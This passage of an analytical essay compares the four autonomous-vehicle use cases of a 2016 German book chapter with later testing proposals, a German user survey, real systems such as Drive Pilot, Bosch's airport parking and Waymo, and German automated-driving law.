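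This is a sensible way out of the trap, because the public carries only a limited risk while evidence accumulates. Much depends on how many accidents are tolerated, and Wachenfeld offers several options. The most cautious is an increase too small to stand out in the accident statistics. A more generous option adds the accidents that human drivers would have caused over the same distance. He also considers tolerating more accidents when the cars carry people with limited mobility, since they have more to gain. The first option is flawed because society would not necessarily accept an increase it failed to notice. The last is hard to justify to a pedestrian, who would bear part of the extra risk without getting the benefit. Wachenfeld leaves open how much harm from such a machine is acceptable to the people exposed to it.

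He also suggests a much shorter test before release, about a twentieth of the average distance between accidents. With the book's motorway figure, that would be 34 million kilometres, slightly less than Mercedes drove for the E-Class. A manufacturer could afford this, but the test would prove very little. It is meant to ensure that one further accident would not be enough to show that the car is worse than human drivers.

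The dissertation also changes the set of use cases. Wachenfeld keeps the interstate pilot and autonomous valet parking but replaces the two more ambitious vehicles with "emergency automation" and "seed automation". Emergency automation leaves the driving to a person and intervenes only where nearly all human drivers would be in trouble. Seed automation begins on a small stretch of road and spreads. His example is Volvo's Drive Me project in Gothenburg, where cars were to drive themselves around a fixed loop without pedestrians, at first only in suitable weather. Unlike the original four use cases, which describe finished vehicles, seed automation describes how a vehicle's territory grows, as a cap on distance requires.

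### Where each vehicle is safe

Even a car that has passed every test will sometimes break down. In *Sicherheitskonzept für autonome Fahrzeuge*, the book's chapter on safety concepts, Reschka works out a safe state for each of the four vehicles. Reschka, who worked at Maurer's university in Braunschweig, follows ISO 26262 in calling a state safe if its risk is acceptable, so a car doesn't have to stop to be in a safe state. It is also in one during normal driving, as long as it keeps its distance, drives at a suitable speed and monitors its own current abilities.

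He therefore considers the term "risk-minimal state" misleading, an objection that Kröger and Brettin repeated in 2026. Reschka's definition is more demanding for engineers because the car has to keep estimating the risk to everyone around it and comparing that risk with a threshold. He knew of no technical solution for this.

The interstate pilot has the advantage of a driver on board. If the car stops on the hard shoulder or in an emergency bay, the driver can continue manually or secure it as the law requires, for example with a warning triangle. If it stops in a traffic lane, the driver can probably drive it away. If the car cannot move, other drivers may see it too late, the passengers may have to get out on the motorway, and the car may block the corridor that traffic leaves for ambulances in a jam. When a problem occurs, the car can also hand over to the driver while it is still moving.

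Autonomous valet parking looks easier, since the car is slow and has no passengers to protect. Its route can avoid roads the car cannot handle, such as those with level crossings. At junctions the car is safe as long as it can cope with the traffic and the priority rules, and if it reaches its limits halfway across, it can continue slowly while signalling to others. But if it breaks down, nobody is there to push it aside or put out a warning triangle, and it can warn others only with its lights. Reschka concludes that somebody must either monitor the car constantly or receive its call for help.

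Reschka also suggests that a remote operator could drive the car to a safer place. This in effect corrects the use case, in which a blocked car waits. On a narrow street, a car waiting for somebody to remove a branch could hold up a fire engine. Reschka knew of no figures on how often this would happen.

For full automation with driver, Reschka combines the conditions for the first two vehicles and adds country roads. The driver can take over or secure the car, but the system can drive at up to 240 km/h and must keep to speeds it can handle. The vehicle on demand is the most difficult case because it has to cope with everything a human driver would, with no driver to fall back on. While moving, it must be able to reach a safe state by itself. Once it has stopped, it depends on outside help, so someone elsewhere must know its condition and be able to respond.

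Reschka regards any of the vehicles as safe if it is standing at the roadside without blocking traffic. For a car stopped in a lane he sets four conditions, and all of them must hold:

- other traffic is not much faster than the stopped car (he leaves the maximum difference open)
- the car is not blocking emergency vehicles or their routes
- a driver or remote operator can move it away soon
- a driver can secure it

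Taken literally, the last condition means that valet parking and the vehicle on demand can never be safe when stopped in a lane, because neither has a driver. They would always have to reach the roadside, as Nevada's rules already required of autonomous cars. To get there, a car may have to change lanes, which requires working sensors and steering, just when something has failed.

### What 1,000 people in Germany thought

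Fraedrich, Cyganski and colleagues (2016), in *User Perspectives on Autonomous Driving*, reported an online survey of 1,000 adults in Germany, conducted in April 2014. They drew the sample from a market research panel and balanced it by sex, age, income and education. After some general questions, they randomly assigned 250 people to each use case, so differences between the groups should mostly reflect the vehicles rather than the respondents.

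Each person read only a sentence or two about the vehicle. The description of the vehicle on demand mentioned that it had no driver, steering wheel or pedals. It did not mention the remote operator or the safe exit, both of which might have reassured people.

| Vehicle | At least slightly willing to use it | Firmly unwilling to use it | Firmly unwilling to replace their preferred transport with it |
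|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate pilot | 42% | 39% | 45% |
| Autonomous valet parking | 53% | 36% | 44% |
| Full automation with driver | 45% | 37% | 42% |
| Vehicle on demand | 35% | 48% | 54% |
| Unspecified autonomous vehicle | not asked | not asked | 27% |

Valet parking was the most popular use case, while 65% were at least slightly unwilling to use the vehicle on demand. With 250 people in each group, the gap between these two is too large to be due to chance, but the small difference between the interstate pilot and full automation with driver could well be. Fraedrich and colleagues suggest that people trusted the parking car partly because they would not be sitting in it. Its benefit is also easy to see, and 54% strongly welcomed not having to look for a parking space. The researchers concluded that valet parking could be a "gateway" to autonomous driving and that the interstate pilot,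 from the users' point of view, probably could not.

Many respondents were uncomfortable with the idea of full automation. Asked about their role in an autonomous car, 64% preferred to supervise it, which Maurer's definition makes unnecessary. Powerlessness was the strongest negative feeling about all four vehicles, but fewer people felt it strongly about the parking car (18%) than about the others (26% to 37%). People assigned to the vehicle on demand did not find it particularly useful in cities, even though planners mainly discussed it as city transport.

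The share of people who firmly refused to replace their preferred transport doubled, from 27% for an unspecified autonomous vehicle to 54% for the vehicle on demand. Firm approval fell only from 14% to 11%, so the main change was that undecided people became opponents. But refusal also rose to at least 42% for the other three vehicles, so most of the increase cannot be due to the missing steering wheel. People may become more sceptical once they have to picture a particular vehicle. The order of the questions may also have affected the answers, since everyone answered the general question first. It is also unclear what it would mean for someone who already prefers to drive to replace their car with one that parks itself.

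The respondents had never ridden in such a vehicle, and 44% said they knew nothing about autonomous driving. Their answers are therefore first reactions to a short description and a poor guide to what they would do after a few rides. The survey was also closely tied to the project, since the Daimler and Benz Foundation paid for part of the survey and Fraedrich and Lenz had helped write the use cases. These ties do not explain the results, which were unfavorable to the project's most ambitious vehicle. Fraedrich and colleagues published the results in a university series without peer review.

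The answers from people with impaired mobility seem to contradict Maurer's hope that autonomous cars would help those unfit to drive. Of the 46 who were asked about the vehicle on demand, 63% firmly refused to use it, compared with 44% of the 204 others. That 63% is only 29 people, and Fraedrich and colleagues considered the group too small for a statistical test. The mobility-impaired respondents also had lower incomes, and people with lower incomes were generally less willing to use the vehicle on demand.

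More importantly, many people with impaired mobility can drive. Across the whole survey, 80% of the mobility-impaired respondents had a driving licence and 74% used a car in daily life. Someone with an artificial hip may find a car easier to use than a bus and not need it to drive itself. Maurer was thinking of people who cannot drive at all. If the same share of the 46 had licences, only about nine did not, far too few to show whether people who cannot drive would welcome the vehicle on demand.

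## The four use cases compared with real vehicles and laws

By late 2026, companies had built something close to three of the four vehicles, but none fully matches its definition. The vehicle on demand, which the authors expected to come later, has grown the most. The interstate pilot and autonomous valet parking, both candidates for an early start, have been much less successful.

### Drive Pilot and the interstate pilot

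Mercedes-Benz came close to the interstate pilot with Drive Pilot, an option for its luxury saloons, the S-Class and the electric EQS. Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority approved the system in late 2021, and Mercedes brought it to Nevada and California in 2023. On suitable stretches of motorway, the car drove itself and the driver could watch a film, read a newspaper or work.

In America the system worked only up to 40 mph (64 km/h), so it was useful mainly in traffic jams. According to Mercedes-Benz's *Approved* (2024), the German authority raised the limit in Germany to 95 km/h in December 2024, for the whole motorway network of 13,191 kilometres. At that speed, the car had to stay in the right-hand lane and follow another vehicle (*Mercedes-Benz: Highly automated up to 95 km/h on the highway*). Heavy trucks may drive at 80 km/h on German motorways, so the driver could often follow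 one while reading a newspaper.

Drive Pilot's limit of 95 km/h is within the interstate pilot's speed class of up to 120 km/h, but Drive Pilot does not qualify because it is a Level 3 system, whose user must be ready to take over within a few seconds. If the driver ignores increasingly urgent prompts, the car brakes to a standstill and switches on its hazard lights. This resembles the safe state in the BASt definition of full automation, but Mercedes intends it for emergencies, such as when the driver suddenly falls ill.

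The interstate pilot's driver, by contrast, may sleep until the exit, because the car must be able to get out of traffic by itself. Mercedes promises only a controlled stop, and a car that stops in its lane may fail Reschka's condition about faster traffic.

Mercedes no longer offers Drive Pilot in the revised S-Class, presented in January 2026, or in the revised EQS. The system cost at least 5,950 euros in Germany, and heise's *Mercedes S-Class Facelift* reports that few customers would pay so much for its modest abilities. In the United States, Mercedes also faced different approval rules in each state. The commercial failure is weak evidence about demand for a true interstate pilot, because a driver who has to stay ready gets only part of the benefit the authors had in mind.

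Mercedes first told WardsAuto that it was working on a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h). But by November 2026, its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, was planning to skip Level 3 and go straight to Level 4, with production cars arriving only after 2030, according to *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026) on the Chinese technology news site 快科技. Autohaus' *Autonom bis 130 km/h auf der Autobahn* reports that Mercedes will soon let drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h. That is faster than the interstate pilot's speed class, but the system is Level 2, so the driver has to keep watching the road.

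### Driverless parking at Stuttgart airport

Bosch and Mercedes-Benz built a parking system that needs no driver. In 2019 they obtained a special permit to run it without human oversight, using development vehicles, in the garage of the Mercedes-Benz Museum in Stuttgart. In 2022 the Federal Motor Transport Authority approved it for customers' cars in one garage, P6 at Stuttgart airport. Bosch's *World first* describes this as the world's first official approval for commercial use of a Level 4 parking function.

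The customer books a space, leaves the car in a drop-off area and starts the process with a smartphone app once everyone has got out. The car drives to its assigned space, using the ramps between floors if necessary, and later returns to a pick-up area on command. If an obstacle blocks the way, the car stops and waits until the route is clear. This closely follows the use case, in which somebody always assigns the parking area and a blocked car waits.

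But the airport system avoids most of the difficulty. The car in the use case drives on public streets among children and cyclists to an address the user chooses, while the car at the airport never leaves the garage. Bosch's sensors in the building monitor the route and supply the information that guides the car, and the car turns this information into steering and braking. Part of the driving robot is therefore in the building, and the car no longer has that part when it leaves the garage.

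Bosch planned to equip several hundred garages worldwide. It is unclear whether even the first one still offers the service in late 2026. Haße (2026), in *Flughafen Stuttgart vergibt Parkbetrieb an landeseigene PBW*, reports that a state-owned company will take over operation of the airport's car parks in January 2027, but does not mention driverless parking. Stuttgart Airport's web page *Valet Parking Apoca* advertises a service in which customers hand over their keys. The airport could offer both kinds of parking, so neither source shows whether the driverless service is still available.

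### A private car for almost every road

Mercedes sells no vehicle that meets the definition of full automation with driver. No car on sale in America in January 2026 met it either, because the only system there that let private drivers look away from the road had ended, as Dnistran reported in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. Even that system had covered only motorways in two states.

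Some cars can drive themselves almost everywhere, but a person has to supervise them. Mercedes calls its version MB.Drive Assist Pro and describes it as "Level 2++", a marketing term not on SAE's scale. It can change lanes, turn at junctions and respond to traffic lights on the way to a destination. In October 2026, Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Start in Stuttgart* reported that Mercedes was bringing this kind of system to Germany and warned readers not to confuse it with autonomous driving.

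A passenger might not notice the difference while everything works, but it matters when something breaks. Mercedes told WardsAuto that to move from the new system to Level 3, it would mainly have to add backup systems for steering, braking and power. Without such backups, even a car that drives well can have no way to reach a safe state after its steering fails. This supports Maurer's view that the hardest part of full automation is doing without a supervisor.

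Car makers have so far offered private buyers either a large driving area with constant supervision or some freedom from supervision in a small area. The use case requires a large area and freedom from supervision. It leaves out the most difficult roads, but "almost the entire" road network of a country is still far more than Drive Pilot covered.

### Waymo and the vehicle on demand

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, provides more than half a million rides a week. Its cars come when called, drive with nobody at the wheel and travel empty between passengers. Remote staff can help when a car has a problem. In these respects, Waymo's service fits the definition of the vehicle on demand.

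Waymo's remote staff have caused some disagreement about whether to call its service autonomous driving. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) quotes Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. "It is not autonomous driving," he said, because there are people behind the scenes. By the standards of the 2016 chapter, remote help does not count against Waymo, because the chapter's vehicle on demand also has a remote operator.

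Waymo falls short of the vehicle on demand mainly because of where its cars can go. The vehicle on demand can use every road from farm tracks to motorways without special approval, while Waymo operates in selected cities under permits that regulators can withdraw. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, another car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned its driverless cars from freeways.

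Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in all its markets. It had done the same after similar incidents in May and gradually resumed the rides from late July, but the changes it made in between did not keep its cars out of construction zones. There were no injuries or collisions. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to such hazards. Waymo is testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, which would not meet Maurer's standard of proof.

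Waymo's record on ordinary streets is good. The company compared more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with the record of comparable human drivers. Its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes, 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries or deaths. These are the company's own figures, but an outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Over the roughly 50 million miles studied, those rates amount to about 64 crashes instead of 203, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

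The advantage varies by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the institute found crash rates 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. A good average across cities therefore doesn't guarantee a similar result in another city, let alone on freeways.

Deaths are harder to judge. Waymo's 270 million miles are about 435 million kilometres, roughly twice the average distance between fatal accidents on German roads in 2012. Wachenfeld and Winner's shortest test would require three times that average without a fatal accident. German figures are only a rough guide to American cities, but they show how long this kind of proof takes even for a large fleet. Reimer adds that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so the older miles may be poor evidence of the present system's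 safety. He also thinks robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand, a much higher standard than the human-level driving assumed in the use cases.

### The order in which services grew

Bosch shared the authors' expectation about parking. In 2022 its board member Markus Heyn said that everyday automated driving would start with driverless parking. The table compares the order the authors expected with what happened.

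| Use case | Expected stage | First steps by the nearest real system | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate pilot | Introductory | German approval of Drive Pilot in late 2021, with the driver as backup | Mercedes has dropped it from the revised S-Class and EQS |
| Autonomous valet parking | Introductory | Special permit in 2019, commercial approval in 2022 | Approved for one airport garage; current operation unclear |
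| Full automation with driver | Later | None | Mercedes expects Level 4 cars after 2030 |
| Vehicle on demand | Later | Waymo's driverless service opens to the public near Phoenix in 2020 | More than half a million rides a week |

The prediction was partly right for valet parking. The museum garage had its permit before Waymo opened its driverless service to the general public. But the parking service did not grow as Waymo's did, although valet parking was the most popular of the four use cases in the German survey. A customer needs a suitable car and a garage with the right sensors, and saves a few minutes. A robotaxi company can sell rides to anyone with a phone, and saves a driver's wages on every driverless ride.

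A fleet can also start small, like Wachenfeld's "seed automation". Waymo chooses its cities, inspects its own cars and can stop all freeway rides at once. Somebody who buys a car to drive anywhere in the country gets much less from a system that works only in some places. The book's definition of the vehicle on demand required it to drive on almost every road, which made it look more distant than it was. No vehicle meets that definition yet, but a more limited version turned out to be a good place to start.

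Events have given less support to the argument that automated driving should start on motorways because their surroundings are simple. Waymo carried the public on city streets for about five years before offering freeway trips to passengers in California in November 2025. It then lost access to freeways over construction sites and police vehicles, which are easy to overlook when describing motorways as places without traffic lights or pedestrians. Wachenfeld and Winner had already given a statistical reason to start somewhere other than motorways.

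### Heavy trucks

Freight gives the motorway argument more support. Aurora, an American company, began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025, mostly on an interstate highway. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of Paccar, the trucks' manufacturer, although Aurora said its system did not need one. Kodiak, another American company, first ran its driverless trucks on private roads in the West Texas oilfields.

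None of the four use cases covers Aurora's trucks. The trucks drive on the same roads as the interstate pilot but, like the vehicle on demand, are meant to run without a driver on board. They also belong to the chapter's 32-tonne weight class, which none of the use cases uses. An American truck at the usual legal limit of about 36 tonnes has about 15 megajoules of kinetic energy at 65 mph. That is about three and a half times as much as the 2-tonne car at 240 km/h, which has the most kinetic energy of its class in the chapter.

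The nine characteristics can still describe such a truck, which carries cargo, weighs more than 30 tonnes and drives on approved motorways among other motor vehicles. The extension concept is the difficult one, because nobody on board can take over at the exit. An operator can build a depot close to the motorway, where a human driver collects the trailer, or have the truck drive the last few streets itself. A truck running between two depots uses far fewer roads than a private car, so a motorway system is more useful to a freight company than to most drivers.

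### What German law requires

Germany has since supplied, in stages, the rules that the authors left open. A 2017 amendment to the Road Traffic Act allowed drivers to turn away from the road while a highly or fully automated system was driving, provided they stayed alert enough to take over when necessary. This suits Drive Pilot, but it does not allow the driver to sleep, as in the interstate pilot use case, even though the law uses the term "fully automated".

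Another amendment, in July 2021, permitted vehicles that need no driver during the journey. In May 2022, the upper chamber of parliament passed an ordinance that added the technical requirements and approval procedures. Bosch and Mercedes-Benz used these rules to get approval for the airport garage.

Under the 2021 act, a driverless vehicle may operate only in an area that the authorities have approved. In the chapter, only full automation with driver needs approved roads. German law is therefore stricter with the vehicle that has no driver to help it, which is more sensible. The chapter also leaves open who grants the approval. Under the act, the Federal Motor Transport Authority approves the vehicle, and another authority, usually one in the federal state concerned, approves the area.

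Each vehicle must also have a "technical supervisor", a person outside the vehicle who can switch off the autonomous driving function and authorise manoeuvres. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the journey constantly. If the vehicle cannot continue without breaking a traffic rule, it must stop and suggest possible manoeuvres, and the supervisor decides whether to allow one. For example, if a fallen branch blocks the lane and the only way round it crosses a solid line, the supervisor may authorise the detour. The vehicle still does the driving, and it must not carry out the manoeuvre if that would endanger anyone.

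The supervisor required by the act is similar to the remote operator of the vehicle on demand. But the act requires a supervisor for every driverless vehicle, including a parking car. In the chapter, the parking car has no outside help, though Reschka thought it needed some.

German law regulates remote driving separately. An ordinance in force since 1 December 2025 allows a person at a control station to steer a vehicle on public roads in approved areas, for a trial period of five years. That person is legally the driver. The authors used one term, "tele-operated driving", for help that could mean driving the vehicle or only making a decision, but German law treats these as different jobs with different responsibilities. The distinction matters after an accident, when a court has to establish whether a person or an automated system was driving.

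The act defines the risk-minimal state as a standstill at the safest possible place with the hazard lights on. This is narrower than Reschka's concept, in which a moving car can also be safe. After the stop, the supervisor must contact the passengers immediately and arrange whatever is needed to protect traffic. If the radio connection fails, the vehicle must reach the risk-minimal state by itself, so the passengers could be stopped in a reasonably safe place with nobody to talk to, at least until the connection returns.

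### Resemblance and influence

The similarities between the chapter and the law do not show that lawmakers used the chapter. Maurer has said that findings from the project reached the transport ministry's round table on automated driving. *Autonomes Fahren* (2015), edited by Maurer, Gerdes and colleagues, describes the round table as the main national forum on the subject, with about 45 members, including car industry representatives, and two meetings a year. The project's researchers therefore had a way to reach the people who prepared policy. But Maurer was describing the effect of his own project, and "findings" could refer to almost any part of a 32-chapter book. A ministry document that cited the four vehicles or adopted their characteristics would be much better evidence.

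Maurer also spoke at a hearing of the ethics commission on automated driving that the transport minister had appointed. In its 2017 report, the commission rejected any ranking of potential accident victims by personal characteristics such as age or sex. The 2021 act also prohibits such ranking, plausibly because of the commission's influence. Maurer's appearance at a hearing does not show that he suggested the rule, and the use cases contain nothing like it.

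The act and the book also had common sources. The BASt working group had described a minimal risk condition before the Villa Ladenburg project began, so both could have taken the idea from there. Limiting a new machine to places where it works is an obvious precaution, and regulators could have thought of it on their own. The act often differed from the chapter where the chapter was most specific, as on approved areas and the supervision of parking cars.
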